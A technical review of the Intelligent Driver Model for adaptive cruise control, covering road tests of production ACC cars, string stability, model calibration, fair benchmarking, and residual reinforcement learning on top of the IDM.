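Fitting shows whether the IDM can imitate a car, but researchers have also used it to control real cars. In *Modeling Cooperative and Autonomous Adaptive Cruise Control Dynamic Responses Using Experimental Data*, Milanés and Shladover (2014), of the California PATH programme, equipped production Infiniti M56 saloons with radios and a computer that could replace the factory cruise controller's commands. They then compared the factory ACC, their own CACC controller and the IDM on public roads.

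Software drove the lead car through the same speed profile each time. The car held 25.5 m/s, accelerated to 29.5 m/s, held that speed and slowed to 25.5 m/s again. It ran this cycle four times, with accelerations of 1/80, 1/40, 1/20 and 1/10 g (about 1 m/s²), and held each speed for 10 s in the first cycle and 20 s in the last two. The IDM's parameters were a = 1 m/s², b = 2 m/s², T = 1.1 s, v₀ = 33.3 m/s, δ = 4 and s₀ = 0. The researchers chose T = 1.1 s as suitable for a commercial ACC, and they set the minimum gap s₀ to 0 because the cars never went slower than about 25 m/s.

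| Controller | Target time gap | Time gap error | Gap during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory ACC | 1.1 s | mostly under 0.1 s | 30 to 35 m |
| CACC | 0.6 s | almost zero | 15 to 18 m |
| IDM | 1.1 s | 0.4 s at the lower speed, 0.7 s at the higher | 38 to 53 m |

The CACC car began to change speed almost as soon as the leader did. The factory ACC car responded late and overshot each new speed, by more when the leader accelerated harder. The IDM car responded later still. Milanés and Shladover concluded that a driver in the IDM car would not feel it was following the car ahead, and they doubted that drivers would accept the IDM as a cruise controller.

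### How much of that result the formula explains

The large gaps were to be expected. With s₀ = 0, the equilibrium gap is vT/√(1 − (v/v₀)⁴), and both test speeds were close to the desired speed v₀ of 33.3 m/s, where the IDM keeps gaps that are too long.

| | At 25.5 m/s | At 29.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for a true 1.1 s | 28 m | 32 m |
| IDM equilibrium gap | 35 m | 52 m |
| The same without the square | 43 m | 84 m |
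| Measured | 38 m | 53 m |

Milanés and Shladover remark that the car seemed to have two different time gap targets, one for each speed. The formula's equilibrium time gap does vary with speed, from 1.36 s at 25.5 m/s to 1.77 s at 29.5 m/s.

The table's third row shows the IDM without the square on the braking term, because the paper prints it that way twice. If the car's software had also omitted the square, the gap would have settled at 43 m at the lower speed and moved toward 84 m at the higher one. The measurements fit the squared formula much better, so the omission is almost certainly a printing error. The researchers did find one real fault on the road. Their first version lacked the max in the desired gap and behaved unrealistically until they added it. With their parameters, the desired gap without the max turns negative once the leader is 3.1 m/s faster than the car following it.

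Part of the sluggishness also comes from the formula. Linearising the IDM, as in the string stability check, shows how fast errors in the gap shrink. With these parameters, the slowest part of the error takes about 12 s to shrink by two thirds at 25.5 m/s and 21 s at 29.5 m/s. The leader held each speed for at most 20 s, so the IDM car spent much of the test still approaching its equilibrium gap.

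With the same parameters, the Improved IDM would have had target gaps of 28 and 32 m, a 4 m swing similar to the factory ACC's, and would have corrected errors in about 8 to 10 s. Milanés and Shladover set a to 1 m/s² because the manufacturer limited acceleration to that value, but this also slowed the car's response to gap errors, which scales with a. They could have used a = 2 m/s² in the formula and let the car enforce the limit, which would have cut the correction time from 12 s to about 9 s.

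According to the formula, these parameters damp speed waves at both speeds, but in the last and hardest deceleration the IDM car braked harder than the leader, probably because of delays in the lidar and the car's speed controller. Milanés and Shladover accept that IDM+ or the Improved IDM could reduce the gap error, but they expect the delays to make lines of such cars unstable anyway. They did not test either variant on a car. They also never ran more than one IDM car at a time, so they did not measure the IDM's string stability.

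### Four cars in a line

Milanés and Shladover drove the factory ACC and the CACC in lines of four cars, with the lead car following the same speed profile for both. Each ACC car overshot more than the one ahead, and the test drivers rated the oscillations unacceptable for normal use. The CACC cars followed smoothly. A simple lag described their speed response to the first car's, at 1.3 s for the second car and 2.5 s for the fourth.

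For simulation, they reduced the factory ACC to a linear rule:

acceleration = k₁ · (gap − T · speed) + k₂ · (leader's speed − own speed)

with k₁ = 0.23 per s² and k₂ = 0.07 per s. Putting this rule into the string-stability condition gives a short test:

k₂T + ½k₁T² ≥ 1

For the Infiniti, with T = 1.1 s, the left side is 0.22. In a simulation of five such cars, the last car slowed to 20 m/s when the leader slowed from 30 to 26 m/s. The researchers estimated that the tenth car in such a line would stop. In another simulation, two ACC cars behind the leader amplified its speed changes, and the seven CACC cars behind them damped those changes.

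### Seven commercial ACC cars

Other production cars share the Infiniti's string instability. *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* (Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues, 2019) tested seven cars of model year 2018 from two makers, from a compact hatchback to a full-size SUV. A lead car stepped through set speeds on its own cruise control, and the test car followed with ACC engaged. GPS receivers recorded positions to about 0.24 m over more than 1,200 miles (1,900 km). The researchers fitted the linear rule above to each car, adding a standstill gap and a sensor delay, and found that all seven fitted rules were string unstable.

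A fitted rule only approximates the car's software, so they also tested one car model directly by driving seven identical cars behind a leader. A speed drop of 6 mph (10 km/h) at the front grew to 25 mph (40 km/h), at which point the last car's ACC switched itself off. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* (Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux, 2025), a review of such experiments, gives 19 mph for the larger drop in the same test. By either figure, the drop at least tripled over seven cars.

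A companion paper, *Modeling adaptive cruise control vehicles from experimental data* (Gunter, Stern and Work, 2019), lists fitted gains for each of the seven cars at its shortest and longest following settings. In the short test, these 14 sets of gains give values between 0.08 and 0.34, where stability requires 1. Every car has a higher value at its longer setting. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) applies the same test to published gains and also classifies commercial ACC as unstable.

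Korbmacher and colleagues attribute this instability to manufacturers' preference for smooth, comfortable driving, which brings long response times. Tests at the AstaZero proving ground in Sweden measured response times of 1.7 to 2.5 s. Korbmacher and colleagues also cite an analysis of a public database of ACC tests in which long time gap settings did promote stability, so whether a car is judged stable can depend on the setting its driver chose. Milanés and Shladover warn that raising the gains to stabilize long lines of cars might make the ride less comfortable behind a single car. They add that the factory ACC they tested was designed with more attention to string stability than many rival systems.

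### How well the IDM reproduces ACC cars

Gunter and colleagues fitted the IDM to the same seven cars and compared it with the linear rule, this time without a delay. The two models did about equally well on runs not used for fitting. The IDM's typical error was 0.41 m/s in speed and 4.2 m in gap, compared with 0.46 m/s and 4.1 m for the linear rule.

In 13 of the 14 fits, the IDM's exponent δ came out between 151 and 156 instead of about 4. With δ = 155, the speed term stays near zero until the car is within a few per cent of its desired speed, so the equilibrium gap is s₀ + vT. The calibration effectively turned the IDM into IDM+, because production ACC cars keep a nearly constant time gap and the original formula does not. The fitted minimum gaps s₀ lie between 14 and 20 m. The tests contained no driving below 15 m/s, so the data did not constrain the gap between standing cars. With these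 values, a simulation of stop-and-go traffic would leave stopped cars unrealistically far apart, by up to 20 m.

The formula printed in that paper also has an error that could have affected the fit. It shrinks the desired gap when the leader pulls away but does not lengthen it when the car is closing in on the leader. If the code used this formula, the fitted model lacked the part of the IDM that brakes early for a slower car.

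In a broader comparison, He and colleagues fitted 90 models to data from seven runs at AstaZero, in which an Audi A6, a BMW, a Mercedes and a Tesla followed an Audi A8, all under ACC. The models combined five basic rules with and without sensor delay, engine and brake lag, and acceleration limits. For each recording, the researchers measured how far each model's error exceeded the lowest of the 90. The plain IDM's error was typically 25% above the lowest, and adding a lag between commanded and actual acceleration cut this to 12%. Adding a sensor delay helped somewhat less. In *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008), by contrast, adding a reaction time did not improve the fit to human drivers. In the AstaZero comparison, Gipps' 1981 model, which picks a speed from which the car could still stop if its leader braked hard, was more accurate than the IDM and came within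 3% of the best model once it included a delay.

The IDM was the most robust model tested. He and colleagues took the parameters fitted on one run and used them to simulate the same car in another, 168 times per model. No version of the IDM collided, including the versions with a delay and a braking limit of 7 m/s². The versions of Gipps' model collided in 10 to 38 of the 168 runs, and those of the linear rules in 32 to 83. This is good evidence for the IDM as a fallback controller, since its parameters will never fit the situation exactly. However, the lead cars only changed between set speeds of about 14 and 28 m/s, so the result does not cover emergency stops or cut-ins.

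### What the IDM lacks as a cooperative controller

The plain IDM has no input for the data that a CACC car receives by radio, such as the leader's acceleration and the speeds of cars further ahead. When a paper compares it with a learned policy that uses this data, part of the difference between them comes from the extra information.

The simplest extension, used in the string-stability check, adds a fraction k of the leader's acceleration to the IDM's output. With the Infiniti's a = 1 and b = 2 m/s², a 2 m minimum gap and the CACC time gap of 0.6 s, a line of IDM+ cars at 25 m/s amplifies slow waves unless k is at least about 0.36, assuming messages arrive without delay. The ACC version of the IDM uses the leader's acceleration only to soften braking, not to start it earlier.

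A designer can extend the model to cars further ahead by giving each car its own braking term, based on its gap and closing speed, and adding the terms. If the cars are evenly spaced, the second car ahead is twice as far away and contributes a quarter as much braking as the first, the third contributes a ninth, and so on. For five cars, the sum is 1.46 times the term for the first car alone, which lengthens the equilibrium gap by about 21%. To keep the intended gap, the designer has to divide s₀ and T by about 1.21. Otherwise, the extended model will look more stable partly because it follows from further back.

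Korbmacher and colleagues cite a comparison by Gong and colleagues in which data from the car directly ahead substantially improved stability over ACC, even without data from the rest of the platoon. They also describe a design by Xing and colleagues that compensates for delays in the vehicle's response and stays string stable at a time gap of 0.1 s. Xing and colleagues tested it in simulation and with two real cars.

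Several published variants build such data into the IDM. Schakel and colleagues used IDM+ for CACC and found in simulation that it damped shock waves quickly. Zhou and colleagues list a cooperative IDM for motorway merging, the EIDM, which combines the states of several vehicles in mixed traffic, and the DC-IDM, which handles errors in the received data. Any of these is a stronger baseline for a learned CACC policy than the original IDM of 2000.

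### Making the benchmark fair

A benchmark IDM should be tuned for the same objective as the policy it is compared with. Jiang and colleagues took their IDM parameters from a fit to human drivers, but trained their policy on a reward for time gap, safety and smoothness. An IDM fitted to human driving will not necessarily score well on that reward. The fair procedure is to search for the IDM parameters that earn the highest reward on the training drives, then score both controllers on drives that were not used to tune or train either one. The IDM has only five or six parameters, so this search takes little computing compared with training a network. Separate test drives matter even for such a small model. When He and colleagues added a lag to the IDM, the fitting error fell by 6%, but the error on other runs fell by less than 1%.

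Both controllers should also keep the same time gap on the road, and giving them the same T does not ensure this. The IDM in the study by Jiang and colleagues has T = 1.5 s but settles at 1.9 s at 25 m/s. A policy that keeps a shorter gap than this will produce a higher flow even if it controls the car no better, and a policy that keeps a longer gap will damp waves more easily. In the Infiniti test, the CACC followed at 0.6 s and the IDM at between 1.5 and 1.8 s, so the comparison did not separate the quality of control from the choice of gap. Using IDM+ or the Improved IDM removes most of the mismatch, but it is better to run both controllers at several time gaps and compare them at each one.

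The comparison must also keep the rest of the car the same. Raju (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Car-Following Models and Controller Formulations*, paired the IDM, a linear ACC rule and a neural network with different low-level controllers, and the results depended significantly on the pairing. A policy trained with a particular delay and lag has learned to allow for them, so the IDM needs tuning under the same conditions. If the policy receives radio data, the benchmark should include both the plain IDM and one that uses the same data, to show how much of the gain comes from learning.

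Crash counts need the most care because simulated IDM traffic rarely crashes, even when its parameters are wrong. Matching the IDM's zero collisions in ordinary following is therefore very little evidence that a policy is safe. The test drives should include lead cars that brake as hard as their tyres allow and cars that cut in at short gaps, with real brake limits and delays for every car. Crashes that the car could not have prevented by braking within its limit should be counted separately.

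## Learning a correction on top of the IDM

A car is travelling at 10 m/s, 17 m behind a leader at the same speed. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, the IDM gives an acceleration of almost zero. A neural network receives the same gap and speeds and returns an adjustment, say +0.5 m/s². The car accelerates at the sum, 0.5 m/s², and both calculations repeat from the new state a tenth of a second later. Engineers call this residual learning. The IDM is the base controller and stays fixed, while training changes the weights of the network, which is the residual policy.

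Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, set out the training loop. For a car it runs as follows at every time step:

1. The base controller computes its acceleration from the current state.
2. The network computes an adjustment, and the training program adds random noise to it so that the car tries something new.
3. The simulator applies the sum and returns the next state and the reward.
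4. The program stores the state, the adjustment, the reward and the next state.
5. It draws a batch of stored steps and changes the network's weights to raise the expected reward.

The program stores only the adjustment, without the IDM's share, so for the learning algorithm the IDM is part of the car, like the engine. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) explains that standard RL algorithms for continuous actions therefore work without modification, and that the base can be any program that returns an action, because training the network doesn't require gradients through it.

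*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) traces the idea of learning a correction on top of an existing controller to feedback error learning in 1988. Johannink and colleagues tried it on a robot arm that had to insert a block between two standing ones without toppling them. When they rotated the standing blocks by 20° either way, the hand-written controller succeeded in 2 of 20 attempts and the version with a learned correction succeeded in 15. Hasan, Chakraborty and colleagues used a learned correction to improve speed advice for human drivers in *Cooperative Advisory Residual Policies for Congestion Mitigation* (2024).

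Learning a correction is attractive for cars because the policy explores close to a controller that already works. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same argument for engine control units. If the noise in step 2 has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² and is independent from step to step, most of it cancels out. Over one second it changes the car's speed by about 0.16 m/s, and the IDM corrects the small drift in the gap. If a network sets the whole acceleration, the drift goes uncorrected until the network learns to correct it.

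### The study by Jiang, Choi and Sun

Jiang and colleagues expect the IDM base to put a lower bound on performance, besides avoiding unstable training. They also expect a model with "safety restrictions", such as the IDM, to help the car learn safe driving faster. In principle, the base can be any car-following model, or even a pre-trained network, as long as it returns an action at every step.

The time-gap term in Jiang and colleagues' reward follows a log-normal curve, which rises steeply from zero, peaks at e^(μ − σ²) seconds and then falls off slowly. They do not publish μ, σ or the weights of the three reward terms, so readers cannot tell which time gap the policy was trained to keep. The safety term applies only below a TTC of 4 s, where it is ln(TTC/4), or −0.7 at 2 s and −2.1 at 0.5 s. A car 5 m behind its leader at 25 m/s therefore receives no safety penalty as long as both cars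 travel at the same speed. Only the lower time-gap reward discourages it from staying there.

The reward in the study by Jiang and colleagues has no term for speed waves, so any damping the policy learns comes indirectly, mostly through the penalty on jerk. An earlier RL design, *Partially Connected Automated Vehicle Cooperative Control Strategy* (2020), penalises violations of string stability directly.

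The communication between the cars is new in their design. Every car runs the same two small networks. The first takes the car's own observation and a message from the car behind, and produces a message for the car ahead, so information travels from the back of the platoon to the front. The second combines this message with one from the car ahead, and produces both the car's adjustment and a message for the car behind. Each car's adjustment can therefore depend on the state of every car in the platoon. The messages are lists of numbers whose meaning the networks learn during training.

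Because all cars share the same weights, a platoon of any length can use the policy without retraining. Jiang and colleagues trained it with 10 followers and tested it with 10 and 20. However, the policy requires messages to pass from car to car in sequence. With 10 followers, nine messages pass forward one after another and nine more backward, and the equations treat all of this as happening within a single 0.1 s step. With 20 followers, there are 38 messages. If each car instead used the last message it had received, at the usual radio interval of 100 ms, news of the first follower's braking would reach the tenth 0.9 s late, whereas an ordinary broadcast would deliver it in 0.1 s. Jiang and colleagues did not test the policy with late or lost messages.

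### Results with ten followers

The policies are trained with DDPG and TD3, two standard algorithms that train one network to choose actions and others to estimate the future reward of those actions. The versions with messages have the prefix CA. MADDPG, a related algorithm, gives every car its own network. The rounded figures are averages on the held-out motorway recordings, with ten followers.

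| Controller | Time gap (s) | Jerk (m/s³) | Speed (m/s) | TTC below 4 s | TTC below 1.5 s | Damping ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM alone | 1.80 | 0.52 | 8.76 | 201.6 | 78.7 | 0.67 |
| Krauss model | 1.99 | 0.45 | 7.96 | 239.6 | 66.2 | 0.62 |
| MADDPG | 1.55 | 0.37 | 9.37 | 298.6 | 86.6 | 0.49 |
| DDPG | 1.72 | 0.48 | 9.82 | 280.6 | 117.2 | 0.55 |
| CA-DDPG | 1.52 | 0.38 | 10.26 | 106.3 | 61.2 | 0.50 |
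| TD3 | 1.71 | 0.45 | 9.72 | 213.5 | 99.8 | 0.57 |
| CA-TD3 | 1.41 | 0.32 | 9.94 | 113.7 | 55.1 | 0.47 |

The two communicating versions perform well. CA-TD3 follows about a fifth closer than the IDM but has 30% fewer counts of TTC below 1.5 s, less jerk and a lower damping ratio. Closer following normally raises the number of close calls, so this is the study's most interesting result.

The versions without messages did worse on safety than the IDM alone, with 49% more counts below 1.5 s for DDPG and 27% more for TD3. This contradicts the promised lower bound only if DDPG and TD3 also added their corrections to the IDM. Jiang and colleagues describe the simulator as adding the IDM's acceleration to the RL action for every automated car, which implies that all the learned controllers used the IDM, but their list of baselines does not mention it. If DDPG and TD3 did use it, their learned corrections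 made a safe controller less safe. If not, the gap between DDPG and CA-DDPG combines the effect of the messages with that of the IDM.

The study does not compare a policy that uses the IDM with the same policy without it, so it does not test whether the IDM speeds up training, which was the motivation for the design. Silver and colleagues did run that comparison on robot tasks, where the base controller cut the training steps about tenfold in one case and hardly at all in another. For cooperative driving, *Multi-residual Mixture of Experts Learning for Cooperative Control in Multi-vehicle Systems* (2025) includes both the plain IDM and a policy learned from scratch among its baselines.

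Jiang and colleagues did not cleanly separate the effect of the messages either. They trained plain DDPG with one follower behind a recorded car and CA-DDPG with ten followers, so the plain DDPG policy never had to follow another simulated car in training, although nine of the ten cars in its test must do so.

### Figures that do not fit together

With ten followers, the main table gives DDPG 117.2 counts of TTC below 1.5 s, but the table comparing 10 and 20 followers gives 66.2. This looks like a copying error in the second table, because its DDPG row has the Krauss model's counts below both 1.5 s and 4 s, and MADDPG's speed. The difference matters because DDPG would be safer than the IDM with 66.2 counts.

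With twenty followers, the same table lists 84.7 counts below 1.5 s for DDPG, 113.1 for CA-DDPG and 194.2 for the IDM. Plain DDPG therefore did better than the communicating version on this measure, although CA-DDPG had fewer counts below 4 s (189.2 against 273.9). Jiang and colleagues still describe CA-DDPG as better at coping with more cars. The unit is also unclear, because the paper uses counts in the text but seconds in the table's column heading. If the counts are summed over the whole platoon, doubling the number of cars should roughly double them, and CA-DDPG's increase from 61.2 to 113.1 would mean about the same count per car.

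The speeds are odd too. All controllers follow recorded cars, and over a long drive a follower's average speed must match its leader's. But CA-DDPG was 1.5 m/s faster than the IDM on average. Over a 60 s drive behind the same leaders, that would put the average follower 90 m further along the road, so every gap would have to be about 16 m shorter. The reported time gaps differ by only 0.28 s, or about 3 m. Most likely, the drives were short and the cars started far from their steady gaps, so the averages partly measure how each controller recovers from its starting position.

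A separate test with strong speed changes supports the same conclusion. Jiang and colleagues call it a stop-and-go scenario, but the cars averaged 24.5 m/s (88 km/h), so they cannot have stopped for long. The IDM's time gap averaged 1.496 s, whereas with T = 1.5 s and s₀ = 2 m its steady time gap at that speed is about 1.9 s. Either the cars spent most of the test away from equilibrium or the simulation used other settings. CA-DDPG again had the lowest damping ratio, 0.332, compared with 0.451 for DDPG and 0.683 for the IDM.

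The communicating policies may still be good, but the size of their advantage, especially in speed and TTC, is much less certain than the paper's three decimal places suggest. The study also reports no collision counts.

### Does the IDM provide a floor?

Residual learning does not guarantee that the learned controller always earns at least as much reward as the base, which is one possible meaning of a lower bound on performance. The network's final layer can start at zero, so that training begins with exactly the base controller, but any later update can make performance worse. Silver and colleagues wanted a method that would never harm a good controller, but in their experiments performance dropped early in training before it recovered and passed the base.

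A weaker and more useful question is how far an adjustment of limited size can push an IDM car towards its leader. Let the policy add a constant r to the IDM's acceleration behind a leader at steady speed v. The car settles where the two cancel:

a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − ((s₀ + vT)/s)²] + r = 0

Solving for the gap gives

**s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)^δ + r/a)**

With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues at 10 m/s, the numerator is 17 m and (v/v₀)^δ is 0.008. Without an adjustment, the gap is 17.1 m. With a permanent adjustment of r = 1 m/s², the expression under the root becomes 0.992 + 0.333 = 1.325, whose root is 1.151, and the gap shrinks by 2.3 m to 14.8 m.

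The next table extends this to other adjustments. Its last column covers a car approaching a standing vehicle while the policy keeps adding a constant acceleration r. This column uses the simplified braking formula from the collision checks, b_k²/b, where b_k is the deceleration that would just avoid a collision. With the added acceleration, b_k settles at b·(1 + √(1 + 4r/b))/2 instead of b.

| Constant adjustment | Gap at 10 m/s | Gap at 25 m/s | Top speed on an empty road | Braking towards a standing car |
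|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 m/s² | 20.9 m | 66.7 m | 108 km/h | gentler and gentler, stops early |
| 0 | 17.1 m | 47.8 m | 120 km/h | 2.0 m/s² |
| +1 m/s² | 14.8 m | 39.2 m | 129 km/h | 2.7 m/s² |
| +2 m/s² | 13.2 m | 34.0 m | 136 km/h | 3.2 m/s² |
| +3 m/s² | 12.0 m | 30.4 m | 143 km/h | 3.6 m/s² |

The gap shrinks slowly because the IDM's braking term grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it exceeds any constant push as the gap closes. The proof by Albeaik and colleagues that an ideal IDM car keeps a positive gap also still holds. An adjustment of at most R adds at most R to the follower's acceleration, so adding R to the constant D in their bound is enough to account for it. For the car approaching a standing vehicle at 20 m/s from 50 m away, R = 1 m/s² lowers the guaranteed clearance from 3.4 to 3.0 cm.

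The analysis above assumes that the brakes can deliver whatever deceleration the formula calculates. With a brake limit B, the approach in the last column stays feasible only while r is below B(B − b)/b. With b = 2 m/s², that allows an adjustment of up to 7.5 m/s² if the car can brake at 5 m/s², but only 1.1 m/s² if its limit is 2.8 m/s². An adjustment that is harmless in a simulator can therefore cause a collision on a car whose cruise control can brake only weakly.

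The order in which the program caps the IDM's braking and adds the learned adjustment affects the stopping distance. If it caps the braking at 8 m/s² and then adds an adjustment of +1 m/s², the car brakes at 7 m/s² in an emergency and takes 28.6 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 25 m. If it adds first and caps the sum, the adjustment usually has no effect in an emergency, because the IDM's braking command is already far above 8 m/s².

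The effect of the policy's adjustment also depends on the base's maximum acceleration a. With the 2000 parameters, where a is 0.73 m/s², the same +1 m/s² cuts the gap at 10 m/s from 18.1 to 11.7 m and raises the top speed from 120 to about 149 km/h. A bound that suits one set of IDM parameters can therefore be far too loose for another. With an adjustment of −1 m/s² and a = 3 m/s², an IDM car has no steady gap behind a leader faster than 108 km/h and keeps falling back.

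The IDM therefore provides a kind of minimum gap if the adjustment has a hard limit and the brakes can deliver the sum of the IDM's output and the adjustment. Jiang and colleagues report no limit on the adjustment. Without one, the bound above does not apply, and a policy that returns +13 m/s² would cancel the emergency braking in the example of the standing car.

### Why string stability need not carry over

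String stability depends on the driving rule's slopes with respect to the gap and the two speeds. When a policy adds its output to the IDM's, their slopes also add. The adjustment's effect on small waves therefore depends on how fast it changes with the gap and speeds, and hardly at all on its size.

At 10 m/s, the parameters of Jiang and colleagues satisfy the condition, with 1.050 on the left-hand side and 0.697 on the right. Suppose the policy learns to hold the gap more tightly by adding 0.2 m/s² for each metre the gap is too long and subtracting the same amount for each metre it is too short. The right-hand side is twice the gap slope, so it rises by 0.4 to 1.097, which is above the left-hand side, and the line now amplifies waves with periods longer than about 29 s. In a small wave where the gap varies by a metre, this adjustment never exceeds 0.2 m/s², so a limit of ±1 m/s² on the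 policy's output would not restrict it.

Such a policy is plausible, because a reward that peaks at a particular time gap favours returning to that gap quickly. Training with one car would not reveal the problem, which appears only in cars further back.

A constant adjustment does less harm. With r = 1 m/s², the car follows more closely and reacts more strongly to speed differences, and without delay the line damps waves better than it does without the adjustment. However, the stronger reaction makes the line less tolerant of delay. At 10 m/s, the longest response delay at which it still damps every wave drops from about 0.57 to 0.45 s.

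For a network that uses only the gap and the two speeds, software can compute the slopes by automatic differentiation and put them into the condition. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) write the condition in this form for neural car-following models in *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models*. This is not enough for the communicating policies, because they also receive the car's own acceleration, and because messages from behind let a wave influence the cars ahead of it, whereas the derivation assumes that influence runs only backward. These policies therefore have to be tested in simulation, using small sine waves over a range of periods. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) also relies on simulation, with only five identical followers.

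Delgado, Nguyen and Taghavifar (2026), in *Residual Learning-Based Control of Vehicle Platoons with ℓ2 Stability Guarantees*, start from a linear platoon controller with an estimator that compensates for unmodelled forces, such as those caused by errors in the assumed vehicle mass. A network corrects what the estimator misses. To prove stability, they cap the network's gain rather than its output. The gain is the largest possible ratio between the size of the network's output and the size of its input over a whole drive. After training, they move the weights to the nearest values that satisfy the cap.

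The proof then uses a small-gain argument. Suppose a disturbance of size 1 can move the vehicle's state by at most 4, and the network responds to a state of size 4 with an output of at most 0.8. The product of the two gains is 0.8, so the disturbance shrinks on each trip around the loop, and the loop settles. If the product is 1 or more, we cannot conclude from this argument that the loop settles. Delgado and colleagues give one such sufficient condition for the single vehicle and another for the string. In their experiments, the correction reduced spacing and speed errors compared with the base alone.

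A cap on gain is the right kind of limit for waves because it also restricts slopes. An IDM base would be harder to handle, because its slopes change with speed and the designer would need a gain for each speed. The guarantee also assumes that the vehicle applies every command exactly, with no limit on braking or on how fast the brakes build up. It therefore doesn't cover hard braking, where the size limit is the useful one. A designer who wants to limit waves and also handle hard braking needs to cap both the gain and the size of the correction.

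### Starting the correction

Silver and colleagues set the last layer of the network to zero, so the correction starts at zero in every state. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) initializes its correction the same way, on top of a certified safe controller, and switches the correction off in a region around the target state.

Starting the correction at zero does not remove the early drop in performance. The drop occurs because the critic, the network that estimates future reward, starts with random estimates, and the policy immediately learns from these estimates. Silver and colleagues first train the critic alone, with the base controller in control, until the critic's error falls below a threshold. A stricter threshold made the drop smaller without noticeably changing total training time. *Grasp and Motion Planning for Dexterous Manipulation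 for the Real Robot Challenge* (2021) describes a fixed schedule for a robot hand that keeps the correction at zero for the first million time steps.

*Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) reports that too much exploration noise destabilises early learning and too little leaves the policy stuck near the base. In cruise control, the jerk penalty makes this trade-off harder. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² at every 0.1 s step produces a typical jerk of 1.4 m/s³, about three times the averages in the table of results. A standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² produces 7 m/s³, and the resulting penalty can mask the reward differences the policy should learn from. Using slowly changing noise, or holding each adjustment for several steps, avoids much of this jerk.

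### Choosing the limit

The best evidence on limiting the correction comes from robot arms and hands. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) restricted the correction to the range ±α and applied it at each step with a probability that rose from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, otherwise using the base controller alone. Without these restrictions, a learned correction improved one type of base controller on only three of six tasks and did poorly on the other type. A small α reduced final performance and a large one slowed learning, but a fairly wide range of values reached similar success rates. Raising the probability too quickly could make training fail completely, while raising it slowly only made training take longer.

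In *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization*, Trumpp, Hoornaert and colleagues (2026) argue that a small fixed limit on the correction also restricts what the policy can learn. In their method for model racing cars, the base controller fades out during training until the network drives alone, which improved driving compared with their baselines. This is sensible for a race car, but a cruise controller trained this way would lose the braking term that keeps its gap open, which is the reason for choosing the IDM.

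The steady-gap formula gives the correction limit the policy needs. With the parameters of Jiang and colleagues, holding a time gap of 1.5 s takes a constant correction of 0.9 m/s² at 10 m/s and 1.3 m/s² at 25 m/s, so a limit of ±1.5 m/s² covers both. Holding the 0.6 s gap of a CACC string would take 21 m/s² at 10 m/s and 19 m/s² at 25 m/s, which amounts to switching the IDM off. A designer who wants short gaps should give the base a short T, preferably in IDM+ or the Improved IDM, which keep the time gap they are set to. The correction can then stay small, though damping waves at such gaps will depend on radio data.

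Faults in the base controller use up the correction allowance in the same way. Jiang and colleagues leave out the max in the desired gap, so their policy may have to cancel phantom braking. *Traffic expertise meets residual RL* (2024), which builds the IDM into a model of the surrounding traffic, includes the max.

The correction's upper and lower limits can differ. An extra 3 m/s² of braking is often harmless where an extra 3 m/s² of acceleration is not, although a car behind has to respond to the braking. The upper limit can also shrink as the gap shortens or the closing speed rises. On an open road, the program should check that the IDM's acceleration plus the correction does not take the car over the speed limit, since even a correction of +1 m/s² raises the IDM's top speed by 9 km/h.

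Recording the policy's adjustments during testing also helps diagnose problems. If the policy stays at its limit for much of a drive, the base has the wrong parameters or the limit is too tight. If it returns nearly the same positive value everywhere, it has mostly learned to follow closer, and an IDM with a constant added to its acceleration would do nearly as well. That modified IDM would be a simple extra baseline, which the study by Jiang and colleagues does not include.

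## Other ways to build the IDM into training

A residual policy keeps the IDM in the car as one term of every acceleration command. Researchers have also used the IDM, or a similar but simpler rule, in the training simulator, or trained a policy that can change only the rule's settings. Others use the rule as a teacher during training and then remove it. The checks from earlier sections apply to the finished controller only to the extent that the rule still controls the car after training.

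### The IDM inside the learner's simulator

RL can need a million or more steps of driving, and each step in a detailed traffic simulator takes time. Model-based RL needs fewer simulator steps because it learns a fast, approximate model of the traffic from recorded steps and trains the policy in that model as well as in the simulator. In *Traffic expertise meets residual RL*, Sheng, Huang and Chen build such a model around the IDM. The IDM predicts the basic movement of the traffic, and a neural network learns to predict the IDM's errors.

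The automated car first drives in SUMO, and the program uses the recording to update the error-predicting network. The program then runs the policy inside the model for k steps from selected recorded states. The policy learns from both the SUMO driving and the driving inside the model. A larger k gives the policy more practice, but the model's errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.2 m/s² puts a car's predicted position off by 10 cm after one second and by 10 m after ten seconds. The program therefore reduces k as the model's measured error grows.

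The policy itself starts from a controller that Stern and colleagues had tested on real cars, not from the IDM. This controller aims for the car's own recent average speed, raises that target a little when the gap is long, and matches the leader's speed when the gap is short. A second network adds a correction.

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on a ring road with 22 cars, a figure-eight track with 14 and a motorway merge. They automated one car on each of the first two and 10% of the main-road cars at the merge. On the ring road, they also removed parts of the method one at a time. All versions used the same learning algorithm, TRPO, which limits how much each update can change the policy.

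| Version | Reward | Average speed | Spread of speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO alone | 1,699 | 3.42 m/s | 0.55 m/s |
| With a learned model, no IDM in it | 1,717 | 3.55 m/s | 0.73 m/s |
| With the IDM in the model | 1,633 | 3.53 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| With the IDM in the model and the starting controller | 1,754 | 4.04 m/s | 0.48 m/s |

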